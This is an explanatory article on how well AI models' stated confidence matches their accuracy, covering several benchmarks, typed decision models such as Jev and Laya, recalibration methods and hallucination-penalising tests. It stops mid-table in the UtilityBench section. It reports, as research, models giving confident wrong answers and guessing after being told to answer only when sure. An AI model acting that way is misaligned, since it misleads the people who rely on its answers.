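The LSAT average combines two very different groups of models. Four models got 95% to 97% of the logic puzzles right, with an average confidence of 94%. The other seven averaged only 37% correct but 78% confidence. The groups don't match how the models are marketed, since both Claude Sonnet models were among the seven and Gemini 2.5 Flash, treated here as a chat model, was among the four. Michael and colleagues kept only the 86 of the original 230 questions to which all eleven models gave a readable answer. That makes the exact percentages uncertain, but the seven models' 41-point gap between confidence and accuracy is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

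Michael and colleagues attach no payoffs to the answers, but the answer threshold gives an idea of how many points miscalibration could lose. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two (a threshold of 67%), a model that was 78% confident on every question and right on 37% of them would answer them all and lose an average of 0.89 points per question. Underconfidence can lose about as many points. On the SAT reading questions, o3 was right 98% of the time but averaged 76% confidence. If a wrong answer lost four points (a threshold of 80%), a model acting on that 76% would always abstain and give up 0.88 points per question. Some of this underconfidence may come from the format, since a model that routinely gives every wrong option a few per cent can't give the right one close to 100%.

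In HaluEval, by contrast, the model sees a passage, a question and an answer, and states the probability that the answer is correct. About half the answers are deliberate fabrications, so accuracy is fixed at 52%, and overconfidence here means giving the answers too high a probability on average. Claude Sonnet 4's stated probabilities averaged 96%, and o3's averaged 54%. An average near 52% doesn't show that a model can tell correct answers from fabricated ones, because a model that always answered 52% would have the same average.

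### LifeEval

These sets are hard to compare because they differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary the difficulty and keep everything else the same. A typical question describes an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses his age at death and estimates how likely the guess is to be within five years of the truth. Other questions allow an error of 1, 10 or 20 years.

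No actual person's death decides whether the guess was right. Instead, the US Social Security Administration's life tables supply the true probability. For a guess of k years and an allowed error of r years, it is

P(within r years) = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, summed over ages i from k − r to k + r

Here qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age, and Sᵢ is the chance that the person in the question lives to age i. For example, suppose a man has reached 80, and a model guesses that he will die at 81, with an allowed error of one year. With made-up death rates of 5%, 6% and 7% at ages 80, 81 and 82, the probability that the guess is correct is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.06 + 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.07, or about 17%, which is the confidence a calibrated model would state.

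The tables also show the best possible guess for each question. Always making that guess would succeed 56.8% of the time on average. The models averaged 53.4%, so their guesses were good, but their confidence estimates were much worse. When the guess had to be within one year, they stated an average confidence of 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%.

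Reasoning models were far better calibrated than chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. Their stated confidence also correlated more strongly with the true probability, at 0.94 compared with 0.48 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3 was the extreme case. It averaged about 80% confidence and hardly adjusted it for difficulty, so its overconfidence rose by almost one point for each point of added difficulty.

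Reasoning models have only a small advantage on BoolQ and SciQ. Averaging the published ECEs in the same way gives 0.10 for reasoning models and 0.12 for chat models on BoolQ, and 0.06 and 0.07 on SciQ. LifeEval may favour reasoning models because they can work out its probabilities, whereas reasoning may help little when a model only half remembers a fact.

Some models may also have memorized the life tables and recalled the probability instead of judging it. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, itself one of the eleven models, read the explanations for signs of this. It found clear use of specific table values in 71% of replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. Removing those and the doubtful cases leaves each of these three models with fewer than 50 replies. Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides better evidence because it has 692 replies with no such signs.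 Its ECE on them is still 0.037, compared with 0.270 for Claude Haiku 3 on 731 such replies.

### The hard-easy effect

The hard-easy effect is overconfidence on hard tasks together with underconfidence on easy ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described it in people in 1977. Michael and colleagues favour regression to the mean as the explanation, rather than vanity or wishful thinking. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does when the difficulty changes.

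Suppose a model gets 50% of the questions right on the hard half of a test and 90% right on the easy half. It can't reliably distinguish hard questions from easy ones, and misclassifies a quarter of each kind. Of the questions it classifies as easy, three quarters are easy and one quarter are hard, so its accuracy on them is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%. Its accuracy on those it classifies as hard is 60%. If the model is perfectly calibrated, it therefore states 80% confidence on the first group and 60% on the second.

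The same answers can also be sorted by their real difficulty. The model's confidence is 60% on three quarters of the hard questions and 80% on the rest, which averages 65%, but its accuracy is 50%. On the easy questions, its average confidence is 75% and its accuracy is 90%. The model is therefore 15 points overconfident on hard questions and 15 points underconfident on easy ones, even though its ECE over the whole test is zero.

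Noise of this kind cancels out over a balanced mix of questions, so it explains the nine-point overall gap only if the tests were harder than the models' confidence allowed for. Michael and colleagues think the tests' difficulty is part of the reason, and that the rest comes from relevant facts a model lacks without any sign that they are missing. LifeEval is also an odd example of this effect, because the difficulty of its questions is obvious. A model that reads "within 1 year" can tell that the question is hard, so if it states 34%, it is failing to use information it has.

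The effect makes it risky to compare overconfidence between benchmarks. The models were 25 points overconfident on logic puzzles and 12 points underconfident on reading, but the puzzles were harder, and equally noisy confidence on both tests would produce gaps in those directions. The gaps therefore don't show that the models assess their reading answers more accurately or more cautiously than their logic answers. A new model can also seem better calibrated than an old one just because the test is easier for it.

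Comparing models of similar accuracy on the same questions avoids most of this. On BoolQ, eight of the eleven models got between 83% and 86% right. Their average confidence ranged from 83% for o3 to 99% for the two Gemini models. That difference reflects how the models assign confidence, because question difficulty can't explain it.

### Confidence in a model's own answer

The source of an answer also affects how confident a model is in it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models a multiple-choice question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They placed the answer either in the model's own previous reply or in the user's message, and tested all four options of each question both ways.

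The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be theirs. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would produce the opposite effect. The average difference in confidence was 16 points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". It varied a lot between models. With percentages, for example, it was 35 points for the larger Qwen3 model and under 2 for the larger Llama. GPT-5.2 showed differences of 8, 11 and 22 points on the three measures.

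Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, since only one can be right. The total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure, when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user.

An easy remedy is to paste the model's answer into a user message before asking for a rating. In the main experiment, this lowered ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average. That result somewhat overstates the benefit, because three of every four answers shown were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence was likely to help. But the improvement also appeared on mathematics problems and on exam questions without listed options. The remedy doesn't remove the larger cause of miscalibration, which is the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured token probabilities, this training raised ECE by 0.13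 on average, while the chat format added only 0.03.

The finding is also relevant to HaluEval, because Michael and colleagues' prompt for that set told the models that they had written the supplied answers themselves. This may account for some of the 17-point gap.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Most of the models in these comparisons are old for late 2026. More recent figures are available for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short exact answer. Each model gives a confidence from 0% to 100% with its answer, and Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports both calibration error and accuracy.

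This is a root-mean-square error, which squares the difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root:

RMS calibration error = √[Σ (nₘ / N) × (accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ)²]

Squaring gives large errors more weight. If half the answers are in a bin that is off by 10 points and half in one that is off by 50, the ECE is 30 points and the RMS error is 36, so the exam's figures cannot be compared directly with the ECEs above.

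They are also hard to compare, because more accurate models have less room to be overconfident. A model that always stated 100% would have an error of about 100 minus its accuracy, which is shown in the last column of the table. The figures for o1 and o3 come from *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025), and those for the four other named models come from a May 2026 table in the encyclopaedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The August 2025 row comes from an older leaderboard, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*.

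| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34 | 80 |
| Most accurate, August 2025 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| Second most accurate, December 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Most accurate, December 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |

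Errors have fallen a long way since o1, but much of the fall is arithmetic. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did hardly better than a model that claimed certainty every time. The most accurate model of December 2026 has a lower error than its counterpart of August 2025, yet it is closer to the always-certain figure. The clear exception is the runner-up, whose error of 20 is the lowest on the leaderboard. (Differences of two or three points mean little. The published 83 for o1 is below its average gap of 85 points, which the formula doesn't allow.)

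Even a low error may not mean that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Han and colleagues replaced each model's confidence ratings with random numbers between 0 and 100. For o3, this gave an error of 36, not significantly worse than the 34 from its own ratings. Those ratings were spread almost evenly over the scale and had little visible relation to accuracy. o3 had a lower error than o1 mainly because it gave lower ratings on a test where most answers were wrong.

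The same model was underconfident on easy material. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, o3 got 97% right and averaged 84% confidence, whereas on the exam it got 20% right and averaged 55% confidence. When Han and colleagues also asked it to explain its confidence, its average confidence on GSM8K rose to 90% and the calibration error fell from 24 to 9, although o3 still gave no explanation.

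The way the exam's makers chose questions adds to the apparent overconfidence. They accepted a short-answer question for review only if several leading models got it wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 candidate questions with 70% confidence and gets 70 right. If the exam keeps only the 30 it missed, the model scores zero on them, though its confidence is still 70%. This selection most affects the models used for filtering, and it affects later models only as far as they make the same mistakes. Errors in the answer key also add to the apparent overconfidence. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. Those subjects make up 18% of the exam, so errors there could lower a strong model's accuracy by about five percentage points without changing its confidence.

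The exam is also becoming too easy to expose much overconfidence. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80.2% right on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of the exam's questions. A model with that accuracy would have a calibration error of only about 20 percentage points even if it were certain of every answer.

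## Text classification: models that return a probability with each label

Software often needs a label instead of a written answer, such as which department should handle a message or whether an email is a phishing attempt. In September 2026, the company TypeSafe released Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for answers the user has listed. Other developers soon released models with the same interface, including Laya, which anyone can download and run. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) uses its title as the name for this class of models.

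A request to Jev contains a text or data record, one or more questions about it, and the permitted answers. For each question, the user can request a choice among up to 255 options, a score on a scale of 2 to 10 levels, or the probability that the answer is yes. A bank might send "My card still hasn't arrived" with 77 possible topics and get back a probability for each. Its software could route the message automatically if the highest probability is above 0.9, and otherwise pass it to a person.

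For choices and scores, Jev returns a separate confidence value. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) gives this value as (Kp − 1)/(K − 1), where K is the number of options and p is the highest probability. With 77 options, the value is almost the same as p. With two options, a probability of 0.8 becomes a confidence of 0.6, so anyone who reads the confidence value as the chance of being right will think a calibrated model is underconfident.

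In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), calls the training method reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. Chat models learn from human preferences or from checks of whether an answer is right, whereas this method aims at "epistemically honest probabilities". TypeSafe has not published the reward, the training data or the model's design. Laya's code shows what such training can involve. Its reward uses strictly proper scoring rules, under which the true probability earns the best expected score. Brom and Weigang point out that this property of the training objective does not guarantee that the trained model will be calibrated on new data. TypeSafe's own evaluations don't establish whether Jev is calibrated either, because they compare it with the average answer of two leading language models rather than with known correct labels.

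### Independent tests of Jev

*Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) used part of Banking77, a public set of bank customers' questions with 77 labels. Jev got 79.5% right with an average confidence of 88.1%, an overconfidence gap of 8.6 points. It gave 41% of its answers a confidence of 1.0, and 97.5% of those were right. Of the answers with confidence between 0.6 and 0.7, only 44% were right.

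Islam works for Verne, a consultancy, but an academic test agrees closely. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, ran all 3,076 test messages from Banking77 and found 79.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.087, against Islam's 0.086. They also tested Jev on 36 other datasets, with one fixed template for each and no tuning on the test questions. The whole evaluation took 346,009 requests and cost less than $10. These are some of the results for questions with a choice of labels:

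| Dataset | Task | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science questions | 98.8% | 0.005 |
| IMDB | Positive or negative film review | 96.5% | 0.019 |
| CLINC150 | Routing requests, 151 labels | 89.5% | 0.025 |
| Banking77 | Routing bank messages, 77 labels | 79.7% | 0.087 |
| Financial PhraseBank | Sentiment of financial news | 73.0% | 0.138 |
| AfriXNLI | Logical inference, mostly in African languages | 64.0% | 0.165 |
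| Emotion | Emotion in short messages | 58.5% | 0.279 |

The ECE over all 279,925 choice answers was 0.028, but three large datasets supplied 63% of those answers. The unweighted average over the 22 choice datasets was 0.061. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22, and its calibration was generally worst where its accuracy was lowest. The Emotion dataset's labels come from hashtags and are noisy, so wrong labels may account for some of that 0.279.

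When Jev answered one yes-or-no question per text, it gave yes an average probability of 46.5%, and yes was correct 51.8% of the time. When it judged each text against many labels, such as 28 emotions, the average was 20.9%, but yes was correct only 4.1% of the time. Jev answers each question separately, so it can't take into account that a text usually expresses only one or two of the 28 emotions.

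An ordinary language model can be about as well calibrated as Jev. Deußer and colleagues gave the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, and read off the token probability of each option's letter. Its average ECE over 33 datasets was 0.075, compared with 0.074 for Jev. A smaller open model, Gemma-4-E4B, did worse, at 0.184. The Qwen result shows that TypeSafe's training isn't necessary for calibration this good.

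Some of these public datasets may also have been in Jev's training data. Jev scored higher on MMLU's calculation-heavy exam subjects (94.3%) than on the rest (91.3%), even though it writes no working and both open models scored lower on those subjects. Deußer and colleagues consider exposure during training the most plausible explanation. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by generating new support tickets and emails whose correct labels follow from written rules. Jev was underconfident on all six main questions about them. Rewording one of the rules without changing its meaning changed Jev's accuracy by as much as 24 points.

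Underconfidence led to worse choices of ticket priority. Each ticket needed a priority from 0 to 4, with a penalty of 2 for each level too low and 1 for each level too high. Suppose a model gives 60% to level 2 and 40% to level 3. The expected penalty is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for choosing level 2 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for choosing level 3, so software that relies on the probabilities chooses level 3. But if level 2 is really right 90% of the time, the expected penalty is 0.9 for level 3 and 0.2 for level 2. Jev made errors of this kind. Choosing its most probable level gave a total penalty of 1,080 per 10,000 tickets, while minimising the expected penalty from its probabilities gave 2,300.

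In the phishing test, a missed attack counted as much as 20 false alarms, so software should flag any email with a phishing probability above 1/21, or 4.8%. Jev gave nearly all legitimate emails a higher probability than that. The rule flagged 498 of 500 emails, about half of which were legitimate.

### Calibration belongs to a model and its data

Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, objects to the idea of selling calibrated probabilities. Calibration compares a probability with a frequency, which depends on the population being measured. Two companies may define spam in the same way but receive different mail. Suppose Jev gives a certain kind of short message with a link a 70% chance of being spam. At one company 70 in 100 such messages are spam, and at the other, where an earlier filter has removed most of the spam, 30 in 100 are. Jev returns the same probability to both, so it must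 be wrong for at least one of them. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a set of political science replications, likewise argues that any calibration Jev's training achieves is on TypeSafe's own data.

If a model gave the exact probability of each label given the full text, a different mix of texts would not affect its calibration. Calibration would fail only if the same text had a different chance of being spam at each company, as in the example. Real models don't give exact probabilities, and their errors vary with the kind of text, so in practice a new mix usually affects calibration too.

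Unfamiliar data doesn't explain some of Jev's errors. Molas cites users who asked about a fair coin and got a 92% probability of heads. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) tested Jev ten times on each of a set of items with a known true probability. Its yes-or-no probabilities matched the truth fairly well, with an average overlap of 0.918 out of 1. Its choice probabilities matched less well and tended to be very high whenever the true probability was at least 50%.

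TypeSafe states, in documentation quoted by Brom and Weigang, that outcomes given probability 1.0 should happen 100% of the time, but that such rates "describe groups of predictions, not a guarantee about any single answer". This addresses the complaint that one confident answer was wrong, but not Molas's objection, which is about which group of predictions the rates describe. The company also describes decision thresholds as specific to each application, which comes close to conceding Molas's point.

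Brom and Weigang tested the statement about 1.0 on requests to a voice assistant, each with five possible labels. When Jev returned 1.00, it was right in 724 of 728 cases in Portuguese and 776 of 780 in English, about 99.5% in each language. Jev rounds to two decimals, so 1.00 can mean any probability from 0.995 up, and these results fit that. Islam's results for the same output do not, because a 97.5% success rate on about 505 answers means about 13 errors, while a probability of at least 0.995 implies no more than two or three on average.

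Calibration also varies by language. Brom and Weigang used English requests to choose a probability cut-off above which Jev should be right at least 95% of the time, then applied it to the same requests in 51 other languages. Accuracy above the cut-off reliably reached 95% in only 8 of them. The direction of the error can also differ between datasets. On Texas police crash reports, which *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) checked against human labels, Jev's probabilities were not extreme enough, the opposite of what Islam found on bank messages.

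On 11 of Deußer and colleagues' 22 choice datasets, the ECE was 0.03 or less, which is good enough for many uses, so "can't be calibrated" is too strong. But a user can't know whether a new task will have an ECE that low without labelling some examples, which can also be used to recalibrate.

### Temperature scaling and other corrections

The most common correction is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for neural networks in 2017. A model computes a raw score zⱼ for each option j and converts the scores into probabilities:

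pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σ exp(zₗ/T), summed over all options l

The temperature, T, flattens the probabilities when it is above 1 and sharpens them when it is below 1. Someone who has only the probabilities can raise each to the power 1/T and rescale them to add up to one, which gives the same result as dividing the model's logits by T. With T = 2, for example, probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% become 69%, 21% and 10%. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on a set of labelled examples.

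Dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest, so the model chooses the same labels and its accuracy stays the same. Any correction that is a strictly increasing function of confidence keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so AUROC and the accuracy of the most confident half are unchanged. Such a correction can make answers with 90% confidence correct about 90% of the time, but it can't move a wrong answer below a right one that had lower confidence.

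Temperature scaling preserves the order of questions by confidence when there are two options, but can change it when there are three or more, because the result depends on all the probabilities. Suppose one question has probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%, and another has 48%, 26% and 26%. At T = 0.5 the leading options get 51% and 63%, so the model is now more confident on the second question.

Three other methods need only the confidence of each answer and whether it was right. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, and isotonic regression fits a rising step function. The last two can assign the same confidence to answers that originally had different confidences, which loses some of the ranking.

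On the bank messages, Islam fitted one temperature to 50 labelled examples, and the median ECE on the remaining messages fell from 0.092 to 0.059. Using 400 labelled examples lowered it only to 0.058. A temperature can't change Jev's probabilities when rounding leaves one option at 1.00 and the others at 0.00, because zero to any positive power is still zero. In 6.2% of Islam's messages, the correct label had a probability of 0.00.

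### Recalibrating Laya

Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, worked through the process for Laya. They used 1,065 support tickets, hardware reports and similar texts that a language model had written and labelled, so accuracy here means agreement with that model. Laya was right on 69.4% of them. Its overall ECE of 0.073 looked acceptable, but it concealed opposite errors on different kinds of question:

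| Question type | Items | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, 3–5 options | 681 | 63% | 69% | 0.75 |
| Choice, 11 or more options | 270 | 95% | 72% | 4.20 |
| Score, 3–5 levels | 89 | 67% | 58% | 1.03 |
| Yes or no | 25 | 84% | 96% | 0.47 |

(Each fitted temperature applies on top of the one already built into Laya. For questions with 11 or more options, the built-in value of 0.5 sharpens probabilities that need flattening.)

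Using a single temperature for all items raised the overall ECE to 0.173, because some groups needed the opposite correction from others. Khan and Misri therefore fitted a separate temperature for each group. They split the items into five parts and corrected each part with temperatures fitted on the other four. This reduced the average of the four groups' ECEs from 0.143 to 0.073.

With temperature scaling, ten labelled items per group lowered that average to 0.089, and 320 per group lowered it only to 0.078. Platt scaling needed about 20 items per group for a similar improvement, histogram binning 40 and isotonic regression 80. Platt scaling outperformed temperature scaling from 40 items per group and reached 0.046 with 320, so it is the better choice when labels are plentiful.

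These figures are somewhat optimistic, because items from the same generator were on both sides of every split. Another of Khan and Misri's tests illustrates Molas's objection on a small scale. When they fitted the temperatures on six of their seven sets of texts and tested them on the seventh, the average ECE was 0.099, and calibration got worse on two of the seven.

### What it costs to send doubtful items to a person

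If doubtful items go to a human reviewer, the confidence threshold for answering automatically is 1 − Cᵣ/Cₑ, where Cᵣ is the cost of a review and Cₑ is the cost of a wrong automatic answer. If an error costs as much as ten reviews, the threshold is 0.9.

Brom and Weigang applied this rule to the Portuguese requests, measuring cost in human reviews, so sending everything to a person costs 1 per item. Jev, which got 94.7% right, reduced the cost to 0.248. The multilingual version of Laya, which got 73.1% right, cost 0.99 as released and 0.79 after temperature scaling. When an error cost as much as 100 reviews, Laya's cost per item was 3.04 before scaling and 1.28 after, so having a person check everything would have been cheaper either way.

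Khan and Misri measure losses in errors instead. Laya was wrong on 30.6% of their items, so answering everything meant 306 errors per 1,000 items. Applying a single cut-off to the refitted confidences rather than the original ones saved the equivalent of up to 28 errors per 1,000 items. The saving was largest when a review counted as 0.15 of an error. Choosing a separate cut-off for each group on the original confidences saved just as much, so the gain came from treating the groups separately and hardly depended on the temperatures.

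The saving was also small. With the cost of an error set at 1 and a review at 0.1, refitting Laya's confidences lowered the cost per item from 0.103 to 0.090. Having a person review every item would have cost 0.100, so the original confidences were slightly worse than no automation and the refitted ones were 10% cheaper. A model that is wrong three times in ten needs better answers, or a better ranking of them, before calibration can save much.

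The cut-off depends on which requests happen to be in the labelled sample. Brom and Weigang simulated choosing the lowest cut-off at which Jev was right 99% of the time on 1,000 labelled Portuguese requests. This method let Jev decide 848 of every 1,000 requests without review, but true accuracy was below 99% in 39% of the simulations. A statistical procedure called Learn then Test, which requires strong evidence before accepting a cut-off, reduced that failure rate to 1.4%. It also reduced the number of requests Jev could decide without review to an average of 338 per 1,000, so about 510 more needed review.

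### The token that carries the decision

Jev and Laya choose a label without writing anything first. Many language models reason in text before they decide, and the token probability of the label can then be almost useless as a measure of confidence. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, using three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models in two ways on 500 examples of either common-sense questions or content moderation. Supervised training taught the model to produce the correct label directly. Reinforcement learning let it write out its reasoning and gave a reward of 1 if the final label was right and 0 if not.

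The table gives accuracy and ECE, both in per cent, for the largest model. The second and fourth test sets were not used in training.

| Test set | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5 / 16.8 | 81.3 / 6.0 | 83.8 / 14.8 | 82.4 / 10.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 91.6 / 7.2 | 91.8 / 4.3 | 94.4 / 4.9 | 95.6 / 1.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.8 / 17.3 | 88.1 / 3.9 | 88.8 / 10.7 | 88.5 / 7.1 |
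| XSTest | 83.6 / 15.5 | 86.8 / 6.8 | 86.2 / 13.5 | 88.7 / 6.4 |

The models were already overconfident before reinforcement learning, which did little to correct this. ECE fell mainly because the models got more answers right while their confidence stayed close to 100%.

To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues drew 64 replies to each training question from the untrained models. In 94.6% to 99.9% of the replies, depending on the model and task, the model gave the decision token a probability above 0.99, whether the decision was right or wrong. Reinforcement learning makes some of a model's existing replies more likely, and these models produced almost no moderately confident replies to reinforce.

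They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that had led to a different label. The decision switched to the new label in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The token's probability therefore reflects how clearly the preceding text points to a label. By the time the model writes "unsafe", its reasoning has already determined that word, so the probability doesn't reflect any doubt about whether the reasoning is correct. This also complicates the comparison with supervised training, because the supervised models wrote no reasoning, which may by itself explain some of their better calibration.

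The remedy changes only how the decision token is trained. An added loss pushes the decision's probability towards 100% if the decision is right, and pushes all the options towards equal probability if it is wrong. Reinforcement learning trains the rest of the reply as before. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the remedy lowered ECE in all twelve combinations of model and test set, by up to 8.4 points. Accuracy usually stayed within about a point, though it fell by 2.7 points in one case and rose by more than two in others.

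Some overconfidence is built into the remedy, however. For a decision that is right with probability q among K options, the added loss is lowest at a confidence of

q + (1 − q)/K

With two options and a 60% chance of being right, the model gives its label a probability of 80%. Yaldiz and colleagues chose equal probabilities as the target for wrong decisions so that the label the model writes would still match its reasoning. This target makes the probability too high by (1 − q)/K, where q is the chance of being right and K is the number of options. The excess is largest for hard decisions between two labels, such as whether a borderline message is safe.

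## Factual questions where a wrong answer costs more than no answer

A text classifier returns a label every time, but a model that answers factual questions can also reply "I don't know". Most tests of factual knowledge give that reply no credit. They award one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this rule rewards guessing. If the chance of being right is q, the expected scores are:

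Guess: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

"I don't know": 0

When a wrong answer scores the same as no answer, a guess has the higher expected score if it has any chance of being right. A random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance, so on average it scores better than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would have an expected score of about −0.99. *Why language models hallucinate* reports that an open model, asked for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Kalai, and told to answer only if it knew, gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

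Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that false statements first arise in pretraining, because a model that can't distinguish a fact from a plausible falsehood will sometimes produce the falsehood. Such statements persist, they argue, because developers then tune models to do well on tests that reward guessing. They want the leading benchmarks to change their scoring, and think that adding more tests for false statements won't be enough. They repeated the argument in Nature in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

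They propose stating a confidence threshold t with each question and deducting t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so that answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right exceeds t. This penalty gives the model a reason to abstain, but the model still has to learn which questions to abstain on. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) studies this problem for an idealised learner of yes-or-no questions. Up to t = 50%, abstaining doesn't reduce the learner's worst-case loss. At t = 90%, where an error adds ten times as much loss as an abstention, abstaining can reduce the worst-case loss by a factor of five at most. For some simple patterns, such as whether a number falls inside an interval, the reduction stays small however high the penalty, once there are plenty of examples.

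### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, built a benchmark with such a penalty. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and tests on leading models helped keep the set difficult. Each question has a short, exact answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, where 24.8 is right, 25 is partly right, and "I'm not certain" counts as abstaining. The models can't search for answers and are prompted to answer only if they are confident.

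Jackson and colleagues report two main figures:

Index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

Hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained)

The hallucination rate is thus the share of questions a model did not answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis reported these rates in October and November 2026:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
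|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

When GPT-6.2 Astra lacked the answer, it usually guessed, while Gemini 4 Argon almost never did. Since the prompt discourages guessing, a high rate of guessing suggests overconfidence, but doesn't prove it, because nobody asked the models for a probability. A model may have had high confidence in its wrong answers, or it may have had low confidence and answered anyway.

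Even a calibrated model can have the worst possible hallucination rate. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, knows this, and answers them all. It gets 60 right and 40 wrong, for an index of +20. Answering was the best decision because it raises the expected index whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, yet the model's hallucination rate is 100%. A model that refuses every question has a rate of zero. On an earlier results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

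The rate also covers different questions for each model, because it counts only those the model failed to answer correctly. On Artificial Analysis' current page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and index (67). It must therefore have got about 12% of all questions wrong, which is 57% of the 21% it failed to answer correctly. That 57% rate is nearly as high as GPT-6.2 Astra's, yet about 87% of Claude Fable 5.2's answers marked right or wrong were right. The same page gives Gemini 4 Carbon a rate of 4% at medium effort, compared with the 11% reported at high effort, though a change in the questions may account for some of the difference.

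A negative index is better evidence of a problem, because it means the model gave more wrong answers than right ones after being told to answer only if confident. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that always abstained, and therefore scored zero, would have ranked fourth. GPT-5 had 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions and scored around −10.

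### UtilityBench: a separate price for each error

AA-Omniscience charges one point for every mistake, whether it concerns coal coke or a drug. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, give each question its own cost, L. Half of their 15,000 questions come from 17 existing sets and have an answer. The other half lack necessary information or rest on a false premise, so the model should refuse. The payoffs are:

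| Question | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | +1 if right, −L if wrong | −2 |
| Unanswerable | −L | +1 |

To set L, Lei and colleagues had language models compare questions in 18,750 groups of four. In each group, the judges picked the question where a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least, assuming that an ordinary adult relied on it. A statistical model turned these choices into a harm score η for each question, and then

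L = 2 × exp(η − median η)

The median cost is 2, the mean is 5.1 and the range is 0.07 to 105. A question about treating a woman's hand tremors has a cost of 14.56, while a question about the body symmetry of an obscure species has one of 0.91. The comparisons determine only the ratios between costs, so Lei and colleagues chose the median of 2 themselves, citing research that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. They also had 25 graduate students judge 1,500 of the questions, and the students' ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the models' ranking. This agreement is strong enough to separate drug advice from trivia, but too weak to rely on for the cost of any single question.

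They tested 20 models from eight developers, with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum, and prompted them to answer only if they had enough information and were confident. To compute the final score, UtilityAUC, they start with a system that abstains on every question and replace its abstentions with the model's responses, most confident first. They average the utility along the way and rescale it from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). In the main test, the only confidence signal was whether the model had answered or refused.

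The table gives the results for six models per 100 questions, worked out from the published rates. The accuracy rank uses answerable questions only.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Proper refusals | Needless refusals | Accuracy rank | UtilityAUC | Utility rank |
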